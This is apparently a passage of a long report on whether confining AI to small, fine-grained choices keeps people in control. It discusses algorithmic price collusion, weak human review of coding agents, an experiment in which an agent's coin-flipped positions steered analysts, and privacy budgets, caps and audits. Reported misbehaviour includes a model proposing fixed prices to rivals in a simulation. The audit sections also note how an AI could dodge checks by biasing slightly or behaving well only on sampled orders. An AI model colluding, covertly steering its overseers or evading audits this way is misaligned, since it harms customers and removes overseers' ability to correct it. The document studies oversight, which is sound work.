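If the purchasing firm's two suppliers each made a $10 margin on a $100 order, a 28% increase in that margin would raise the price by $2.80. Any sensible limit on a single order would easily allow that, but over 10,000 orders it would cost the firm $28,000.

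#### Language models that set prices

Language models need far less practice than the simulated learners of 2020. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes to itself for later rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

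Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents with that reminder set lower prices than agents without it, though still above the competitive level. A manager approving the instructions would probably have thought either version harmless. The agents' notes also suggest that some avoided price cuts so as not to start a price war.

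Models newer than GPT-4 can attempt open price-fixing when they are able to communicate with competitors. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, competing with other AI models in a simulated vending-machine business, had written to its rivals to propose common prices. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Because the setting was artificial and the instruction extreme, the test doesn't show that deployed pricing agents commonly do this.

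#### Rent-setting software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, alleging that landlords shared confidential data on rents and leases through the software and that its recommendations helped them avoid competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, with no admission of liability.

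The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in downturns, as a landlord with better information would. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the average affected rent. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month in a December 2024 report. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, and the gap between them shows how uncertain that is.

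In the simulations, the programs could learn about each other only from public prices. The Department of Justice alleges that competitors' data passed more directly, through one company's software. Because a landlord would see only one building, they could review every recommendation and find it reasonable.

#### Why a limit on each price does not help

A price ceiling would protect customers only if whoever set it knew the competitive price, which changes with costs and demand. Banning large price jumps would not help either, since prices can climb in small steps. More promising remedies change the conditions under which the software competes, such as the RealPage settlement's restriction on private data and online marketplace rules that show customers the cheaper sellers first. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest found in simulations that such marketplace rules can lower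 the prices that learning programs reach.

Human supervision is also weaker in the pricing case. Knight's managers wanted to stop the trades as soon as they understood them. A petrol company that sees its margins rise by 28% has no reason to step in, even with good monthly reports. The low-stakes argument only covers losses as measured by what the people in charge care about, so it doesn't rule out harm to customers when the company profits from it.

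### What the cases share, and what famous failures leave out

Knight's software, the selling algorithm and MCAS each had a rule that set the next action without taking enough account of earlier ones. Knight's Power Peg code no longer counted completed trades. The selling algorithm recalculated its pace every minute from trading volume that its own sales had helped to create. MCAS reset each time the pilots corrected it. In all three cases, a running total of shares, price movement or stabiliser movement would have revealed the danger well before the end.

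Pricing fits this pattern less neatly. The harm to each customer adds up, but no seller breaks a limit by charging a high price. The harm comes from how several systems respond to one another, so a monitor inside one company could miss the cause even with a perfect record of that company's prices.

The four cases also differ in how strongly they show that limiting software to fine-grained choices can fail to keep it safe. Knight is the clearest example, because the customers' choices were harmless and the loss came entirely from how the software carried them out. In the flash crash, the coarse choice, a $4.1 billion sale with no price limit, was itself risky. MCAS made fine-grained decisions, but the stakes were always high because it had authority over a flight control that could bring down the aircraft.

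People remember these systems because they failed, which makes failure look more common than it is. SMARS alone handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, so the company operated with them for over a year before a loss of this size. It did lose nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a system used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether other systems could fail in similar ways.

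Accident reports alone cannot show how dangerous a missing limit is, because they do not record how many companies lacked one and came to no harm. Investigators start with a failure and trace its causes, and with hindsight almost any missing check looks decisive. The reports also leave out occasions when automation prevented a disaster, such as when Auto GCAS pulled an unconscious pilot's aircraft out of a dive.

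Famous cases can also make the danger look smaller, because slower harm is easier to miss. Knight's loss took 45 minutes and the flash crash lasted about half an hour, so nobody could overlook them. A slow rise in margins at thousands of petrol stations prompts no emergency inquiry, and economists found one only because Germany had collected prices from almost every station. That study is better evidence than any of the accidents of how often small automated choices change an outcome, because it also counted the stations where nothing happened.

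## Whether people still make the coarse choice

Knight Capital's customers chose which shares to trade before SMARS handled their orders. But an AI that drafts plans, compares options and summarises results can influence the coarse choice too. Premise 1 of the claim requires people to make that choice, and a signature alone does not show that they did. The person who signs also needs enough time, skill and information to reach a different answer from the AI's.

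### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at MIT, developed the idea of human supervisory control in the 1960s while studying how people on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steered every movement had to keep stopping to see what had happened. It was easier to send the arm a goal, such as picking up a rock, and let a computer at the other end work out the movements.

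Sheridan later listed five jobs that remain with the person. For the purchasing firm, they look like this.

1. **Plan.** The manager decides what to buy this year and how much extra to pay for reliability.
2. **Instruct.** The manager gives the AI the approved suppliers, the budget and the rules.
3. **Monitor.** The manager reads the monthly report.
4. **Intervene.** The manager changes the rules or switches the AI off if something goes wrong.
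5. **Learn.** The manager uses the year's experience to plan the next one.

The safety claim relies mostly on planning and intervening, but a supervisor who neglects the other jobs will do these two badly as well. If the manager knows the suppliers only through the AI's reports, they will base next year's plan on those reports.

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, which show how gradually a decision can pass to a machine. At one level the computer lists every option. At successively higher levels, it narrows the list to a few, recommends one, or carries out its recommendation if the person approves. Above those, it acts unless the person objects in time, or acts first and reports afterwards. A manager who approves a single recommendation is still formally choosing the supplier, just like one who compares the whole list.

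### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the others to the operator, including taking over in an emergency. The operator then must handle the most difficult situations with the least practice.

People lose skills they don't use, and they learn how a process behaves largely by running it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If the computer decides faster than the operator can, or uses more information, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic controls may also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until they can't compensate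 any further.

If the purchasing manager spent ten years placing orders before the AI arrived, they might notice that B's delivery dates have become suspiciously round numbers. A successor who has only read monthly reports probably wouldn't, and the reports may not include delivery dates. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the fewest chances to practise.

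A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of skill loss among doctors in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before their clinics started using AI to help spot growths, and in about 22% afterward. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

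### Approving an agent's requests

The best data on approval come from coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 99.9% of the commands were safe.

Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a bad request. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the AI model that screens actions in auto mode.

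| Who blocked the dangerous command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the AI check | 137 |
| Only the AI check | 800 |
| Only the person | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the AI check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. The share the testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

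The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. But a catch rate of one in seven is so low that more careful users could do several times better and still miss many dangerous commands. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

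Many users had already stopped reviewing some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People look harder at plans than at individual requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference supports reserving human attention for coarse choices, but it doesn't show that people can spot a bad plan, since a user may reject one simply because it isn't what they had in mind. To find out, someone would have to slip a flawed plan into real work, as the research company did with commands.

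### Twice as many changes, and no larger share reverted

Developers can also supervise an AI by reviewing its finished code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

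The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Supervision changed much more over the same period.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
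| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company's total pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved without comment about twice as many as before.

A steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in broken code, because people soon notice when a program stops working, and undoing the latest change is often the quickest repair. He et al. draw roughly this conclusion and warn that the revert rate doesn't capture many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

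The number of reverted changes can grow even when the share reverted does not. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. The share reverted therefore fell, but if each bad change takes as much effort to undo as before, developers now spend more time undoing changes.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to one change and decide to undo that change rather than patch the fault. The revert rate could therefore stay flat because the code is as good as before, because AI reviewers catch the faults that people used to catch, or because nobody has found the faults yet. These explanations imply very different levels of risk.

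*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) describes a related problem called masking. Suppose an AI gets two thirds of its work right and a reviewer fixes 70% of its mistakes. The finished work is then 90% correct, and anyone who judges the AI by that figure will overrate its accuracy by about 35%. Azevedo recommends basing the amount of authority an AI gets on its work before correction. A revert rate can't be used for this because it measures code that has already been through tests and review.

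Reverts tell us even less about who made the coarse choice. If an AI suggests a feature that nobody needs and the feature works, nobody has an urgent reason to remove it. The purchasing firm's nearest equivalent to a revert rate is the share of parts it sends back, which would reveal a faulty batch but not that an AI always buys from A.

Review has become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of code review at 224 organisations, compared June 2026 with early 2024. Comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for other changes. Since both fell, the decline isn't limited to AI-written code, and reviewers may have less time for everything.

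When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. But it also cites research in which the people involved often steered the agent without independently checking its output.

### Formal and real authority

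Even a careful reviewer may depend on AI to understand what the AI did. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention, but 89% checked whether AI comments on the code were valid.

In a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who actually decides depends on who has information. A boss has formal authority over which project to choose, and both the boss and a subordinate can investigate the options. If the boss learns which project is best, the boss decides. An uninformed boss won't pick at random, because some projects would be disastrous. If their interests overlap enough that following the subordinate's recommendation is better than doing nothing, the boss approves it, and the subordinate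 has real authority.

Let E be the chance that the manager learns enough to choose independently, e the chance that the AI does, and α the chance that the AI's preferred option is also the manager's best. Then

chance that the AI decides = (1 − E)e

chance that the manager gets the best option = E + (1 − E)eα.

The table assumes that the AI always has the information, so e = 1.

| Manager is informed | AI decides | Manager gets the best option if α = 80% | If α = 30% |
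|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% of the time | 99% | 80% | 31% |

The manager signs every decision in all three rows. If the AI mostly wants what the manager wants, the manager's loss of real authority does little harm. If it doesn't, the result depends heavily on how often the manager investigates. The strong form of the safety claim is supposed to hold whatever the AI's aims are, so it can't depend on α being high.

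Aghion and Tirole also pointed out that an overloaded boss has less time to investigate each decision, which gives subordinates more real authority. The software company's reviewers likewise had less time for each decision when their load doubled. One of the economists' reasons for leaving subordinates alone is that staff may stop looking for good projects if the boss keeps overruling them. That reason applies less to AI, because there is no obvious reason for a purchasing AI to respond this way.

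An AI that drafts the options can have real authority even over a well-informed manager. Suppose there are ten possible plans and the AI shows the manager three. The manager knows what they want, picks the best of the three and never asks what else was possible. The AI can get any plan chosen except the manager's two least favourite. For example, it can get the eighth-best chosen by showing it alongside the ninth and tenth. If the AI had to show nine of the ten plans, it could secure only the manager's first or second choice.

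### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, when experts work with AI, the agent writes code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure, how to interpret unclear evidence and what to do next. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts.

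Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice programme helped farms and then recommend whether to expand it or end it. The analysis required four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which answer Claude Code would favour. Claude Code argued honestly for that answer, and the analysts didn't know that the answer had been assigned.

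On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance, so the result is consistent with the coin having determined about 72% of the decisions. The agent's position also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

The decisions about method then shaped the coarse choice. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from the sides the agent had taken on those decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. When the agent instead argued directly for expanding or ending the programme, the effect was about 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance. In this experiment, an AI may have had more power over the main decision by influencing the details than by arguing openly for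 an outcome.

A larger study would need to confirm that comparison. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers hadn't committed to in advance. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, also notes that they registered their plan for the main analysis only after the first 17 participants had started. Because both answers to each question were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and an analyst with no strong view might reasonably accept a good argument.

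The analysts' own accounts would have misled an auditor. They correctly remembered most of what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

People can keep more control by settling the important details themselves. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested how much an AI analyst's conclusion about a cause of disease depended on whether the question's framing fitted its prior beliefs. With loose instructions, the two framings produced conclusions 88 percentage points apart. The gap fell to 72 points when the user defined the effect to estimate, and to 54 when the user also identified which measurements came after the exposure. The user needed statistical knowledge to give those instructions,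 and Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose that kind of knowledge.

### Where European law draws the line

European law has to deal with the same question of when an AI that only helps is really deciding. The European Union's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including several in hiring, credit and education. Companies that supply such systems must meet requirements on matters such as record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

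- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a letter
- look for patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

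The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or finances. Software that files job applications by date could therefore be exempt, but software that ranks applicants by their likely performance could not, even if a manager makes every final decision.

The supplier decides whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasoning. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance with examples by February 2026 but missed that deadline. Under the Act, the high-risk rules for these listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's lawmakers provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

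Article 6(3) treats a preparatory task as a sign of low risk, but the decisions about method in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment were also preparatory, and they did much to determine the recommendation. A system that makes such decisions might fail the condition that it not materially influence the outcome. However, the supplier has to judge this before anyone uses the system, and the influence depends on how readily users follow it.

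In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice looked at how lenders actually used the agency's scores. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a debt and sells it to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

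The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court ruled that calculating the score is such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

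The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank decided, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain, because by its own account it had decided nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and SCHUFA had much of the real authority.

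The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The court set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The law protects only individuals, so a company that loses orders because of a purchasing AI couldn't rely on it.

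### Whether small influences change the supervisor's views

An AI could also alter the coarse choice by gradually changing what the supervisor believes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested gradual persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

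Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Small influences on beliefs therefore didn't add up the way a small loss on every order does. This may be because few everyday conversations lead to economic policy, which would have given the covert chatbot few chances to argue.

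This is reassuring about hidden nudges on unrelated subjects, but a manager's AI has a reason to discuss suppliers every day, and the manager expects it to give advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent likewise argued openly about the decision at hand and hid only that its side had been chosen by a coin flip, so it was more like the open conversation than the covert chatbot.

The effect of open persuasion fades, at least in politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when researchers contacted them again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A short-lived effect can still matter if the manager signs a year-long contract on the day of the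 conversation.

Social media feeds are a closer match for an AI that only chooses details, because the software just decides which posts to show and in what order. The evidence on their effects is mixed. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

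Ranking posts by their content had a clearer effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model scored posts for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved such posts up or down the feed. Showing more of them made people feel colder towards the other party, and showing fewer made them feel warmer, each by around two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that switching to a chronological feed is too blunt a change to show such effects reliably.

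Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the null results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made their opinions more conservative. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The switch did not detectably change which party they supported or how they felt about the other side.

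Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this. The algorithm led new users to follow more conservative activists, and people kept following the same accounts after it was switched off. The chronological feeds of those who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could also explain why switching the algorithm on had a different effect from switching it off.

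A purchasing AI could have a similar effect on its manager. Suppose it keeps highlighting supplier A's new products in its reports, and the manager starts reading A's newsletter and stops taking calls from supplier B. If the firm later discovers the bias and replaces the AI with one that treats both suppliers equally, the manager will still know much more about A when choosing next year's suppliers.

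## Limits on totals, resets and audits

A manager who has come to know supplier A much better than B is a poor check on an AI that favours A. The firm can rely less on the manager's judgement if it caps what the AI does in total, gives the AI fewer options, checks orders at random, keeps a way to undo mistakes, or has developers train the AI differently.

### Spending a privacy budget

Privacy researchers have worked out the theory of cumulative limits in the most detail. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's healthcare and can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The employer can't learn anything about any one person from that number alone, but if it rises by one on the day someone joins the firm, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant.

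*Differential privacy* guards against this by adding random noise to every answer. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer y,

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y].

When ε is small, the employer is almost equally likely to see a given answer whether or not the new employee is pregnant, so the answer reveals very little about whether she is.

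Suppose the employer asks k questions and each answer gets its own independent noise. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Each of these can differ between the two databases by a factor of at most e^ε, so the product can differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). This result is called *simple composition*, and it means that k answers with a privacy loss of ε each have a total privacy loss of at most kε. An organisation can therefore set a limit on the total loss in advance, subtract each answer's loss from it, and refuse further questions when none is left.

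Answers become less accurate as an employer asks more questions. If the total is kept at 1, a single count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. For 100 counts, simple composition requires noise with a standard deviation of about 141 people on each count, which would make the counts useless in a firm of 500.

*Advanced composition* often gives a much lower total. The privacy that one answer actually costs depends on the noise. It can fall anywhere between −ε and ε, and it averages at most ε²/2, so over many answers most of the variation cancels out. If people accept a small probability δ that the limit fails, Steinke shows that the total cost is at most

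ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε²/2.

For example, suppose the purchasing firm has a secret plan to accept or refuse the takeover offer, and the AI picks A at random on 50.25% of orders if the plan is to refuse and on 49.75% if it is to accept. Each order then costs about 0.01. The last column gives the chance that an observer who knows the pattern guesses the plan correctly, if both plans were equally likely at the start.

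| Orders | Simple limit | Advanced limit (δ = one in a million) | Chance of guessing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 50.25% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 94% |

The advanced limit depends on fresh, independent randomness in every answer. An ordinary purchasing AI has no such randomness, and a fault in the model can skew every order in the same direction. The firm can therefore use only the simple sum to limit its losses.

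A privacy budget holds even against someone trying to break it. According to *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016), the composition theorems still apply when an analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. An AI that wanted to expose an employee could not exceed the limit, as long as trusted software added the noise and kept the count.

The accounting is harder if the analyst also chooses how much of the budget to use on each question. Simple addition still works, but the advanced formula may not, because an analyst can keep asking until chance has made the loss unusually high and then stop. For this case, Rogers and colleagues designed a *privacy filter*, which cuts off access before the total passes the budget. Its limit grows at the same rate as the advanced formula's but is somewhat looser.

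The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use differential privacy, though NIST, the American standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to assess.

Budgets of this kind need a quantity that software can measure for each action and whose total limits the harm. Money qualifies, and so does privacy loss once trusted software adds the noise. Overheating in the machine with 20 parts does not, because it comes from one combination of parts, so there is no amount to subtract from the budget for each part. Nobody knows how to measure a paragraph of advice this way either.

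### Total exposure in the stock market

American brokers have had to keep a running total since the SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates.

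Suppose a customer has a limit of $2 million and faulty software starts sending orders for $10,000 each. The broker's system adds up the orders before they go out and rejects the 201st, even if no single order looks suspicious.

The rule leaves the size of the limit to the broker. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) say that setting it takes "reasonable business judgment", and that the broker should be able to show how its limit meaningfully restricts exposure. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a poorly chosen limit, which allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, or 63 times a normal day's trading. Merrill Lynch's controls failed to stop erroneous orders on at least 15 occasions, and two stocks briefly fell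 by 99%. This limit applied to single orders, but a limit on a total can be just as far out of proportion.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has found that problem too. Its *Market Access Rule* page lists firms that set unreasonable daily totals and firms that exempted certain types of order from their checks. FINRA also found firms with weak procedures for ending temporary limit increases on time. An AI agent that can ask for a higher budget whenever it runs out has much the same loophole.

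How well a limit on totals works also depends on what the software counts. The SEC staff point out that a broker using several separate control systems has to coordinate them, since four systems with a limit of $1 million each would allow $4 million. Subtracting sales from purchases can hide most of the risk. Knight Capital ended the morning of its trading failure with $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, a difference of only $350 million.

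It is hard to say how much harm the rule has prevented. By 2016 the SEC had penalised six brokers under it, including Knight, but nobody publishes a count of the runaway programs that a limit stopped after a few seconds.

### How wide a range to allow

A firm can also narrow the options for each choice. In the late 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström studied how much freedom a boss should give a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. The boss sets the permitted decisions, and the subordinate picks a favourite. In 2008 Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out the best set of permitted decisions for a wide range of cases.

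For example, suppose the AI decides how many thousand units of a part to order. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI knows this number and the manager does not, but the AI always wants to order b more than the right number. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the right one.

With a cap of c, the AI orders b too many whenever the cap allows it, and orders exactly c otherwise. The expected loss is

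b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3,

which is lowest at c = 1 − b. If b is 0.1, the best cap is therefore 0.9, or 900 units. The AI reaches this cap when the right order is between 800 and 1,000, and 900 is the average of those cases.

| Extra units the AI wants | Loss with no cap | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss if the manager always orders 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 900 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
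| 300 | 0.0900 | 700 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 500 | 0.2500 | 500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

For the AI biased toward ordering 100 extra units, the best possible cap removes only 13% of the loss. The cap has no effect when the right order is below 800, so in four cases out of five the AI still orders 100 too many. Taking away the AI's discretion would cause almost ten times as much loss, because the manager would no longer benefit from what the AI knows. A cap helps most when the bias is large, and a maximum only helps if the AI orders too much, not too little.

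If the bias is a fixed habit, the manager can remove the whole loss by subtracting 100 from every order. But an AI that deliberately wanted more stock would respond by asking for another 100.

A limit on the average is harder to get around. Suppose the AI orders 100 different parts, the right amounts are independent, and the average order may not exceed 500 units. If the AI orders too many of one part, it has to order fewer of another. It does best by shifting all the orders by about the same amount, which brings them close to the right amounts. The expected loss per part falls to about 0.0008. Alexander Frankel has shown more generally that such caps work well when there are many independent decisions.

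The manager has to know the right average, though. If demand grows and the right average rises to 600 while the cap stays at 500, the AI orders about 100 too few of every part, and the loss is back to 0.01.

### How many choices to check

A firm can run audits without predicting the AI's bias in advance. If 1% of orders are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen orders are all fine is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so an auditor needs 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

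| Share of orders that are faulty | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. Testers whom Anthropic showed dangerous commands spotted only one in seven. An auditor with the same detection rate needs about 2,100 checks when 1% of orders are faulty.

An audit of 299 orders could be clean even if almost 100 of the year's 10,000 orders were faulty. That may be acceptable if each faulty order costs $10. But if a single faulty order could stop the factory, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it, and auditors would have to check 9,500 orders for a 95% chance. Auditors should also pick the sample after the AI has placed the orders, so that an AI with its own aims cannot behave well only on the orders that will be checked.

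Checking a sample measures quality but hardly improves it. Azevedo calculates how much work a reviewer must check to reach a target. Suppose an AI gets 55% of its work right, the reviewer catches and fixes 65% of the mistakes they see, and the firm wants 80% of the finished work to be right. The reviewer then has to check at least

(0.80 − 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.65) = 85%

of the work. If they caught only half the mistakes, even checking everything would not be enough.

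#### Testing totals

An auditor who checks orders one at a time can miss a bias. If an AI should send half of all orders to A but sends 55%, no single order breaks a rule, and the excess shows up only in the total.

The excess grows faster than the variation due to chance, so it eventually stands out. This table shows how many orders a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate needs for a 95% chance of detecting the bias.

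| Share of orders sent to A | Orders needed | Time needed | Gap between the suppliers' sales by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,300 | 7 weeks | $13,000 |
| 52% | 8,100 | 10 months | $32,000 |
| 51% | 32,500 | 3 years | $65,000 |

A smaller bias does less harm per order but more total harm before the test detects it. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of orders needed to detect it, so the gap in sales at detection doubles. An AI that wanted to favour A without being caught would do best to favour it only slightly.

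The firm also needs to know A's fair share of orders to run the test. If A offers the better deal on 55% of orders, choosing A 55% of the time is no sign of bias. For some biases, the firm can avoid this problem by randomising. If it shuffles which supplier comes first on the page, an unbiased AI should pick the first one half the time, whatever the suppliers' merits.

Testing for many patterns produces false alarms. A firm that tests 100 patterns at the 5% level should expect about five alarms from an AI with no bias. It can use a stricter threshold of 0.05% for each pattern, which only doubles the number of orders needed to find the 55% bias, from 1,300 to 2,600.

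Running totals also reveal slow changes. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up each period's deviation from a fixed target, a method now known as CUSUM. The share of faulty parts, for example, creeps up from 2% by 0.05 percentage points a month, too slowly for the manager to notice from one report to the next. After 15 months at 830 parts a month, the rate has reached only 2.75%, but the firm has received about 50 more faulty parts than the 249 expected at 2%, an excess of more than three standard deviations.

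Tests on totals find only patterns in what the firm records. They should also use records that the AI can't edit, such as suppliers' invoices.

### Undoing a mistake

The sooner someone corrects a fault, the less it costs. Checking daily instead of monthly lowers the firm's $8,300 ceiling to about $270. But daily checks do not help the firm find a bias that takes seven weeks of orders to show up, because the correction delay includes the time needed to gather enough evidence.

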